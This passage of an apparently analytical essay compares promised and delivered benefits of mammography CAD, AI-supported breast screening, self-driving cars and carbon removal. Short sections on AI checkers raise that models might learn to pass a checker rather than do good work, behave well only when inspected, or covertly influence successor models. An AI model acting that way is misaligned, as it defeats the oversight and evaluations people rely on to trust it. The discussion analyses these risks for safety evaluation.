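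R2 said its $179,500 machine detected up to 85 percent of missed cancers. Some doctors had doubts from the start. Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called the machine "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" in Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

CAD spread slowly until insurers paid for it. In 2000, Congress required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover it. Medicare paid $17.14 per examination in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). At the 2003 rate, a clinic needed about 9,400 examinations to earn back the original list price. Use among Medicare patients rose from 4.8 percent of screening mammograms in 2001 to 26.9 percent in 2003 and 74 percent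 by 2008.

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues traced how this happened, Health Imaging's *AIM* reported. Manufacturers lobbied for Medicare coverage, which they saw as critical, and members of Congress may have feared seeming to deny women an advance against breast cancer. Congress had closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to ask about the evidence.

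### CAD in ordinary clinics

Two large American studies later compared mammograms that radiologists read with and without CAD. The studies measured sensitivity, the share of women with breast cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared. The researchers learned who had cancer by checking registries for diagnoses in the year after each mammogram.

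The earlier study, from 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker in that period, so the researchers could compare results there before and after. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. It covered readings by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009.

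| | Seven facilities before CAD | The same facilities with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled for more tests, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
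| Cancers found, per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, false alarms and biopsies clearly rose. The gain in sensitivity could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer detected, and that measuring its effect on sensitivity properly would take roughly 750,000 mammograms.

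Lehman and colleagues came close to that number and found no improvement on any measure. False alarms had not risen in their data, but radiologists found no more cancers either. The result held when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience doesn't explain it. At the most favourable end of their margin of error, CAD added about one percentage point of sensitivity, compared with the eight the FDA had announced.

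The researchers also looked at 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time. These radiologists caught 89.6 percent of cancers without it and 83.3 percent with it. That would mean CAD did harm, but they advised caution because the finding came from a subgroup. Neither study was randomised, and clinics may have used CAD more for women whose images were hard to read. The case that CAD failed to deliver the promised benefit is therefore much stronger than the case that it made radiologists worse.

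Some earlier studies were more favorable to CAD. Karla Kerlikowske, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, used pooled results to estimate its effect. According to figures quoted in Health Imaging, using CAD on 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers but also lead to 1,190 more false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't settle whether finding those cancers justifies the false alarms and biopsies. The FDA's announcement did not raise this question of desirability.

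### Why good test results did not become better screening

The main reason is that cancer is much rarer in a screening programme than in a laboratory test. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them with cancer. With CAD, they caught 42.1 percent of the cancers, up from 32.2 percent, but recalled 23.9 percent of the healthy women, up from 16.9 percent. That came to about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected, which most people would accept.

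The laboratory figures were accurate for the test group, which had about three healthy women for each woman with cancer, but a real screening programme has around 200. If the radiologists behaved the same way in a real programme, they would raise well over a hundred extra false alarms for each extra cancer they found, which is roughly what happened at the seven American facilities.

Radiologists can keep false alarms down by ignoring most of CAD's marks, but then they may ignore the useful ones too. In the same test, CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked something in 82 percent of the cases without cancer. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic view of CAD, in which it raises sensitivity by 20 percent. Radiologists would then find about one more cancer per thousand women, but they would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

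CAD may also have changed how radiologists treated the places it did not mark. Patient Care Online described an experiment in which radiologists read the same kinds of cases with and without CAD. Of the visible cancers that the software marked, they caught about 83 percent whether or not they used it. Of the visible cancers it left unmarked, they caught 37.4 percent without CAD and 30.1 percent with it. Radiologists were supposed to use CAD to supplement their own reading, but some seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

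CAD was best at finding cancers that were probably less important to catch. It was good at spotting specks of calcium, which often accompany ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that has not spread beyond the milk duct and usually develops slowly. Lehman and colleagues found that reading mammograms with CAD detected more of these growths (1.2 per thousand mammograms, against 0.9 without it) but no more invasive cancers. A count of "cancers detected" gives both equal weight, although finding an invasive cancer early is far more likely to save a life.

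### The Swedish trial

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A trial in Sweden tested whether newer software could replace most of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

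The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be aggressive, and some are tumours that grew quickly after a clear mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference of 12 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more.

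The researchers had designed the trial to test only whether AI-supported reading was not much worse than reading by two radiologists. They had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20 percent more interval cancers. The pessimistic end of the range was 18 percent more, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed.

Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and this difference was statistically significant. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the gain did not come from recalling more healthy women. It also appeared for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, the opposite of the pattern with CAD. (The percentages look low beside the American ones partly because the Swedish researchers counted missed cancers over two years, not one.)

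It may seem odd that sensitivity rose clearly while interval cancers did not clearly fall. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives the other figures needed to see why. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers:

- With AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 percent.
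- Without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74 percent.
- With AI, if interval cancers had not fallen at all: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78 percent.

About two-thirds of the rise would have happened even if interval cancers had not fallen. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women, but only about 0.2 fewer per thousand appeared between screenings. The rest of the extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may have helped, or they might never have caused trouble. The panel thought the benefit was real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a good reason for optimism, but longer follow-up would be better evidence.

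Interval cancers are a proxy too. Kristina Lång, a radiologist and the trial's senior author, said in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that they are "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", but nobody has yet shown that fewer women die when AI is used. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not involved in the trial, praised it in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), but noted that it tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not measure cost-effectiveness.

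The firmest result is that radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings. Most of that reduction follows from the trial's design, because about 90 percent of examinations went to one reader instead of two, which cuts 200 readings per hundred women to about 110. The trial was needed to show that radiologists could skip those readings without missing more cancers.

Evidence from Denmark and Germany supports the Swedish result, which is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one hospital system. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand screenings with AI, while false alarms fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about as many women either way.

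### What changed between the two generations

The software improved a great deal. ImageChecker already used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, but newer systems use much deeper ones and can also rank whole examinations by risk. CAD gave every radiologist more to look at on every image, while the Swedish software let radiologists spend less time on images that were almost certainly normal and put a second reader on the risky ones.

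The evidence improved at least as much. In 1998 the manufacturer ran the studies, which mostly showed what the software could mark. Charities and the government paid for the Swedish trial. Its researchers randomly assigned which women got AI and, before seeing the results, chose an outcome close to what patients care about. They also compared the software with two radiologists. Sickles had said that CAD was not as good as another radiologist, and the newer software has passed roughly that test.

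The law did not require this change. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record shows that the agency moved ImageChecker's type of device into a less strict category in 2020. The current rule, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires makers to show that such software improves readers' performance, but a reader study can still count as proof. The rule covers software that marks images, not software that sorts them as the Swedish system did.

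As of 2015, computer-aided detection (CAD) did not work as promised, but it would have been wrong to conclude that computers would never help radiologists read mammograms. The promise made in 1998 had no deadline, and something like it came true in 2026 with a different product. In the meantime, American insurers were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD.

### From tumours to AI systems

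Using one AI system to check another's work is similar, because software marks suspicious places and a person decides what to do about them. Some of CAD's problems will probably recur. Serious faults are rare, so a checker that does well on a test set full of faults may produce mostly false alarms in daily use, and reviewers may look less carefully at whatever it leaves unmarked. Anthropic's estimate of how many past bugs automated review would have caught resembles Burhenne's study of old films. Both came from running a checker over known misses, and it remained unclear in both whether a busy person would have acted on the warning.

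Unlike tumours, however, AI systems might change in response to the tool used to check them. If a developer trains a model on a checker's verdicts, the model may learn to do good work, or it may learn only to do work that the checker passes. A model that can recognise an inspection could also behave well only during it. A checker's accuracy can therefore fall without anyone altering the checker, and a trial as careful as the Swedish one would predict accuracy less reliably for next year's models than for next year's mammograms.

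It is also harder to find out what an AI checker has missed. The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because most dangerous tumours eventually make a woman ill, and a doctor then diagnoses them. A subtle flaw in alignment research, or a model's hidden attempt to influence its successor, may never be discovered. If a checker catches 30 such attempts, nobody can calculate its sensitivity, because nobody knows whether there were 33 attempts or 1,000. Developers can plant faults and count how many the checker finds, but this has the same weakness as the 1998 studies, because the planted faults may be unlike the real ones.

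Ordinary software bugs are much closer to the medical case, since many eventually cause a visible failure. A company could randomly assign code changes to review with or without an AI checker and count the failures over the following year.

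## The promise that self-driving cars would be safer

Developers of self-driving cars promised that their vehicles would crash far less often than human drivers. The usual argument starts from the statistic that human error is a factor in about 94 percent of crashes, which the trade magazine FenderBender (2020) attributed to automotive safety experts. A computer never gets drunk, tired or distracted, the argument goes, so replacing the driver should prevent most crashes. The benefit would be large. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, states that crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013.

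### What the 94 percent leaves out

The statistic describes what human drivers do wrong, which doesn't show what a computer would do in the same situation. Someone who drives too fast in heavy rain has made an error, but a computer programmed to keep up with traffic would make the same one. A computer may also make mistakes that no person would.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers finance, tested the argument before there were many driverless cars to observe. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how its researchers went through the files of more than 5,000 crashes that police had reported, and sorted the drivers' errors into five kinds:

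- Sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or seeing a hazard too late.
- Predicting, such as misjudging a gap in traffic or what another driver would do.
- Planning and deciding, such as speeding or following too closely.
- Execution, such as swerving too hard.
- Incapacitation, from drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself and had perfect sensors. These vehicles should prevent the 23 percent of crashes caused only by perception errors and the 10 percent involving an incapacitated driver. The other two-thirds might still happen if the cars took the same risks as people.

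A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why self-driving cars need more than good perception. The software in an Uber test vehicle at first had trouble identifying Elaine Herzberg, who was at the side of the road. After identifying her, it failed to predict that she would cross and then failed to avoid her, and she died.

Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020) reported an industry group's objection that IIHS had wrongly assumed the cars would prevent only crashes caused by perception errors and incapacitation. The group estimated that the cars could avoid 72 percent of crashes. It had a point, because a car can also obey speed limits, but IIHS had itself said that the cars could avoid more crashes if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40 percent of the crashes, and many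 of those errors were choices that a passenger in a hurry may want the car to make too.

This is a good model of how to assess a promised benefit before deployment. The researchers used existing records, split one large claim into parts, and found the part that depended on a decision nobody had yet made. They replaced the claim that self-driving cars will prevent most crashes with a conditional one that outsiders could check later: the cars will prevent most crashes if companies design them to drive more cautiously than their passengers might like.

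### How many miles would prove it

The obvious alternative is to drive the cars and count the deaths. Kalra and Paddock worked out how much driving that would take.

Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 0.0000000109. The chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ.

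Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. If its cars were really as dangerous as human drivers, it would have had a clean record by luck with probability Rⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, the tester needs that probability to be no more than 5 percent:

Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) = −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

People drive about 92 million miles per death, and the fleet has to drive three times as far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

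If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than people, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles, or five centuries for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can show a 20 percent reduction in injuries after 161 million miles. People therefore learn about injuries first and use them as a proxy for deaths.

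Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale. They recommended simulations and other tests, pilot projects, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

The same arithmetic applies to any rare disaster. To show with 95 percent confidence that an AI agent does something catastrophic in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about three million tasks without a catastrophe. Even that would prove little if the agent could recognise the tests, because it might behave differently once deployed.

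### The 40 percent fall that outsiders could not check

In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, reported that the crash rate of Tesla cars fell by almost 40 percent after the installation of Autosteer, a part of Tesla's Autopilot that helps with steering while the driver stays responsible. The finding came from an investigation of Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida, and it looked like early proof of the promised safety benefit. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeated it on Twitter the same day.

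Tesla had supplied the data, and NHTSA published neither the number of crashes nor the number of miles driven. A small statistics firm in Maryland asked for these figures in February 2017, sued in June, and got them in November 2018. NHTSA had argued that releasing them would harm Tesla's ability to compete.

NHTSA calculated that the rate of crashes in which an airbag went off fell 39 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. It had counted 86 such crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation (1.33 per million miles) and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it (0.81 per million miles). But *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) reports that for most of the 43,781 cars, nobody had recorded the mileage at which Tesla installed the software.

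For 14,260 of the cars, NHTSA counted 15 crashes from before Autosteer was installed but none of the miles driven before it, which made the earlier crash rate look higher than it was. For another 8,881 cars, NHTSA left out the miles driven between the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. Those miles came to 2.6 times the "before" miles it did count for these cars.

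Only 5,714 cars, or 13 percent, had complete records. Their crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

The data were too poor to say with confidence whether Autosteer made crashes more or less likely. The firm warned that it could not vouch for the data, and its own model oddly showed that cars driven further were less likely to crash. These cars were also an unusual group, and NHTSA had never compared them with Teslas that lacked Autopilot. Separate research on insurance records found 13 percent fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in injury claims.

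By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own calculation "cursory". When the reanalysis came out, the agency told Autocar it was reviewing the report "with interest". By then, the 40 percent figure had circulated under a regulator's name for two years, although the evidence came from the company whose product was under investigation.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has much better evidence than Tesla had. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

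Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a difference of 82 percent. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The main types of injury crash were:

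| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

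Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of its injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo.

IIHS, which had questioned the promise in 2020, later compared 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same four cities. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

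A 68 percent cut is about twice what IIHS had estimated for cars that drive like people. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because IIHS assumed a country full of self-driving cars, but they suggest that Waymo met IIHS's condition by building a car that takes fewer risks.

Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in the same areas, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, a standard that Streetsblog USA (2026) considers far too low. The right comparison depends on the decision. A city that wants to know what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary traffic needs a comparison with the average driver, but a sober, careful person choosing between driving and hailing a Waymo needs one with sober, careful drivers. The second comparison isn't possible yet because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel. The age of the cars explains little of the gap between Waymo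 and human drivers. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Unreported crashes also complicate the comparison with human drivers. Waymo has to report even minor contact, but people don't report roughly a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, using a national estimate of underreporting that may not fit every city. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower, rather than 82 percent lower.

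Minor crashes are harder to compare. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), IIHS found that Waymo's advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4 percent worse than people. Yet Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggested that inconsistent rules about what counts as reportable might explain the 35 percent figure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids counting miles by comparing only the mix of crash types, for every company that files reports. It also points to especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, though this method can't measure how often the cars crash.

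The evidence is weakest on deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its 271 million miles are close to RAND's threshold of 275 million, but that threshold is for a fleet with no deaths, measured against a national rate that includes motorcycles, lorries and every kind of road. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, contains almost no snow, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. It pools several years of software, so the average could be good even if a recent version drives worse.

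In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal", a word Tesla had used about Autopilot in 2016. Waymo is much more justified in using it, because anyone can download its crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation.

### Late, and in a few cities

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, three years late. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in a commercial ride service by 2021, but gave up on the project in 2022. Elon Musk said in October 2016, on the day Tesla announced that all its new cars had "Full Self-Driving Hardware", that one would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but this did not happen. People remember these promises partly because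 the companies missed them, so these examples can't show how often such promises are missed.

The gap in breadth is larger. Kalra and Paddock were writing about cars that could go anywhere a person can drive, in any conditions. In July 2026, Waymo offered public rides only within set service areas in just over ten cities, and its cars could still ask a remote human for help in confusing situations. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, about 11,000 times the mileage in Waymo's whole comparison. The promised crash rate has largely been achieved where Waymo operates, but people were attracted by the promise of fewer deaths nationwide, and a fleet this size can hardly affect the national toll.

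Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) quotes Eric Teoh, the IIHS study's lead author, as saying that the present system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion" of the service. Of the 736 Waymo crash reports that IIHS examined, only 22 percent described crashes serious enough to compare with police records.

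## Carbon removal and the cost of relying on a promise

People waiting for a self-driving car are no worse off than before if it arrives late, but a late remedy can do more harm if governments were counting on it and relaxed their other efforts. Critics of climate policy have made this complaint for years about carbon capture and storage (CCS) and carbon removal. CCS separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and buries it, while carbon removal takes out carbon dioxide that has already been emitted into the air.

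Planting trees is the oldest way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) came to matter most in climate planning. Crops absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a facility burns them or turns them into fuel, and its operator captures and buries the carbon dioxide this releases. In theory, this produces energy with negative emissions.

### How removal got into the climate models

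Kenneth Möllersten, a doctoral student in Stockholm, wanted to know whether Swedish paper mills could earn carbon credits by burying their emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *Timeline*, he presented the idea at a conference in Cambridge in April 2001, where it excited Michael Obersteiner, a scientist in the audience. The two published a short paper with colleagues later that year. Obersteiner says they meant bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) as a backstop, which governments should have ready in case the climate turned out worse than expected, while planning to meet an ambitious target without it.

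Governments take much of their climate advice from integrated assessment models, computer programs that combine the climate, the energy system and the economy and are usually used to find the cheapest way to meet a target. Around 2005, new estimates of how strongly the climate reacts to carbon dioxide suggested that even the lowest scenarios gave at best an even chance of staying below 2°C of warming, so modelling teams started adding bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) to produce lower ones. In 2007, experts working with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, picked a very low scenario with negative emissions as a standard for further research, and other teams tried to reproduce it. By the IPCC's 2014 report there were 114 similar scenarios, most of which included carbon removal.

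In *The trouble with negative emissions*, Anderson and Peters (2016) explain that the models use so much BECCS because they often assume perfect knowledge of future technology and because they give less weight to later costs. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2070 costs $100, and cutting a tonne of emissions in 2020 costs $50. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the removal counts as about $9 in 2020, so the model selects it over the cut. At 1 percent, the removal counts as about $61, so the model selects the cut.

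A temperature limit also corresponds roughly to the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit, called a carbon budget. Anderson and Peters put the budget for a likely chance of staying below 2°C at 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes from 2016, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time. In many of the 76 scenarios they examined, later removal was about as large as the whole remaining budget, so the world could emit roughly twice the budget and remove the excess later.

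Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, ran one model with and without carbon removal. Both versions below limit warming to about 1.75°C by 2100 and discount costs at 5 percent.

| | With later removal | Without removal |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions each year in the 2020s | 2.9% | 10.9% |
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 | 28.6 billion tonnes | 12.1 billion tonnes |
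| New renewable power each year in the 2020s | 330 gigawatts | 930 gigawatts |
| Fossil fuels' share of final energy in 2030 | 65% | 37% |

A government could follow either column and truthfully say it was aiming for the same temperature. The yearly cut with removal also depends on the discount rate, and rises to 6.2 percent when that rate is 1 percent.

### Thirty years of promises

Similar promises were made before BECCS, according to McLaren and Markusson (2020) in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*. They divide climate policy since about 1990 into five phases, each with its own way of stating the target and its own favoured technologies.

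| Phase | How policymakers stated the target | Technologies they hoped for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | A stable level of greenhouse gases | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power | Britain's nuclear revival produced one more plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a given date | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, CCS | Some gains from efficiency and fuels; CCS hardly left the research stage |
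| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration in the air | CCS on fossil fuels, early BECCS plans | Negligible deployment |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A carbon budget | BECCS and other removal | Most of it stayed in the models |
| Paris, 2015 | A maximum temperature | More removal, including machines that filter the air | Unproven at scale when they wrote |

McLaren and Markusson think the same thing happened each time. Modellers first include a technology as a cheaper way to meet the target. Other climate action is then delayed, partly because something better seems to be coming. Eventually modellers can no longer meet the target without the technology, although hardly anyone has built it. They think the next such technology may be one that reflects sunlight away from the Earth.

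They do not accuse anyone of bad faith. Scientists and modellers may make these promises sincerely, and the delay may be apparent only in hindsight. Their national examples come mostly from Britain. A history like this can show that promises and delay occurred together, but not that the promises caused the delay. Governments had many other reasons to avoid expensive and unpopular policies.

### Mitigation deterrence

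In climate policy, mitigation means cutting emissions. Mitigation deterrence occurs when people cut emissions less, or later, because they expect or are considering some other remedy. More generally, a promised remedy can lead people to take fewer precautions now, whether or not it arrives.

The harm from weaker emission cuts depends on whether carbon removal works. If it works as well as it does in the models, Anderson and Peters expect only a small and temporary overshoot of the temperature goals. If governments cut less and removal then fails, they expect a rapid temperature rise like the 4°C path that people feared before the Paris Agreement. Poor communities that emitted little would suffer most, which is why Anderson and Peters call reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They still want research on removal, and possibly deployment, but they advise planning emission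 cuts on the premise that it will not work at scale.

A milder rule may seem better suited to a technology with a decent chance of working. Grant and colleagues tested one by giving their model a known risk that removal would be unavailable after 2030. A 20 percent chance of failure was enough to justify cutting between 3 and 17 billion tonnes more in 2030. The top of that range roughly equals the gap between the two 2030 figures in the table above. A fairly small risk can therefore justify acting almost as if removal will fail, because a world that relies on removal and doesn't get it has to make the missing cuts later and faster.

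### What was promised and what got built

In 2008 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, called for 20 large carbon capture and storage (CCS) demonstration projects by 2010. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, set out a path in its *Technology Roadmap* to 100 projects by 2020, capturing about 300 million tonnes a year, then 850 projects by 2030 and 3,400 by 2050. In 2010 the IEA conceded in *Carbon Capture and Storage 2010* that the G8 goal "remains a challenge".

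*Global Status of CCS 2026* (Global CCS Institute, 2026) reports 113 projects in operation at the end of July 2026, with a capacity of 68 million tonnes a year. The number of projects has therefore passed the target for 2020, six years late, but their capacity is less than a quarter of what the IEA expected. The number of projects overstates progress because the average project is about a fifth of the expected size. Capacity can also overstate progress, since plants can capture less than their full capacity.

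*Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports IEA data from February 2026 that list 75 carbon capture and storage (CCS) projects, accounting for 62.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is under 0.2 percent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions, and oil companies use about three-quarters of the gas to push more oil out of old wells. Under the 2009 roadmap, 38 power-sector projects were to be running by 2020, but today seven coal plants capture their carbon dioxide. Some of that shortfall is good news, because wind and solar power became so cheap that there was less reason to fit CCS to coal plants.

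BECCS is further behind. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that three American plants buried about 0.51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, down from 0.61 million in 2023. The 2025 amount offsets about seven minutes of the world's fossil-fuel emissions. Anderson and Peters had found that many scenarios assumed BECCS would be mature and in large-scale use as soon as 2030.

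### The case for keeping removal in the plans

Defenders of the models reply that leaving removal out would be unrealistic. Some emissions, such as those from making cement, are very hard to eliminate, so removal has to balance them. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that every scenario that stops the rise in temperature uses billions of tonnes of removal. Forests already remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, so the world needs to greatly expand existing removal as well as develop new methods.

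Removal also saves money if it works. In the model that Grant and colleagues used, meeting the 1.75°C limit cost about 1 percent of GDP with removal and 3 percent without it. *The Economics of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edenhofer, Franks and colleagues, 2024) adds that removal gives governments more choice about when and where to act, and lets them return to the target after overshooting it.

Some of the scientists who answered Anderson and Peters in print compared carbon removal to a life preserver, which is worth throwing even if it may not save the swimmer. Geoengineering Monitor's *The promise of negative emissions* also gives Anderson and Peters' reply that relying on removal is like letting someone jump into a torrent because a rescue device might be invented in time. Both comparisons are fair, because they concern different decisions: whether to develop removal, which Anderson and Peters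 support, and whether to emit more today because of it, which they oppose.

People often try to settle the dispute by saying the world needs to do both: cut emissions and remove carbon. *Beyond ‘doing both’* argues that saying this does little to prevent deterrence unless the speaker also explains what it means, including how small a part removal can play. Edwards and colleagues report that in cost-effective scenarios that fit the Paris Agreement, emission cuts provide at least 80 percent of what is needed to reach net zero.

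Grant and colleagues modelled what would happen if governments cut emissions as though carbon removal would fail and then treated any removal as a bonus. They found that warming by 2100 would be up to 0.5°C lower. If governments instead kept expecting removal in the next decade and it never happened, they would miss their targets by 0.2 to 0.3°C.

### Did the promise really reduce effort?

In the models, the promise of later carbon removal certainly reduced near-term emissions cuts, because the models treat a tonne removed later as a substitute for a tonne cut now. It is much harder to show that any government cut less because of that promise.

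The clearest example may be the "capture-ready" power station, which is built with space for CCS equipment but without the equipment itself. McLaren and Markusson say the promise of fitting it later helped companies keep building fossil-fuel plants. In its 2009 roadmap, the IEA recommended capture-ready designs but warned that they cut no emissions until someone installs the equipment. Even in this case, the companies might have built the same plants without the promise.

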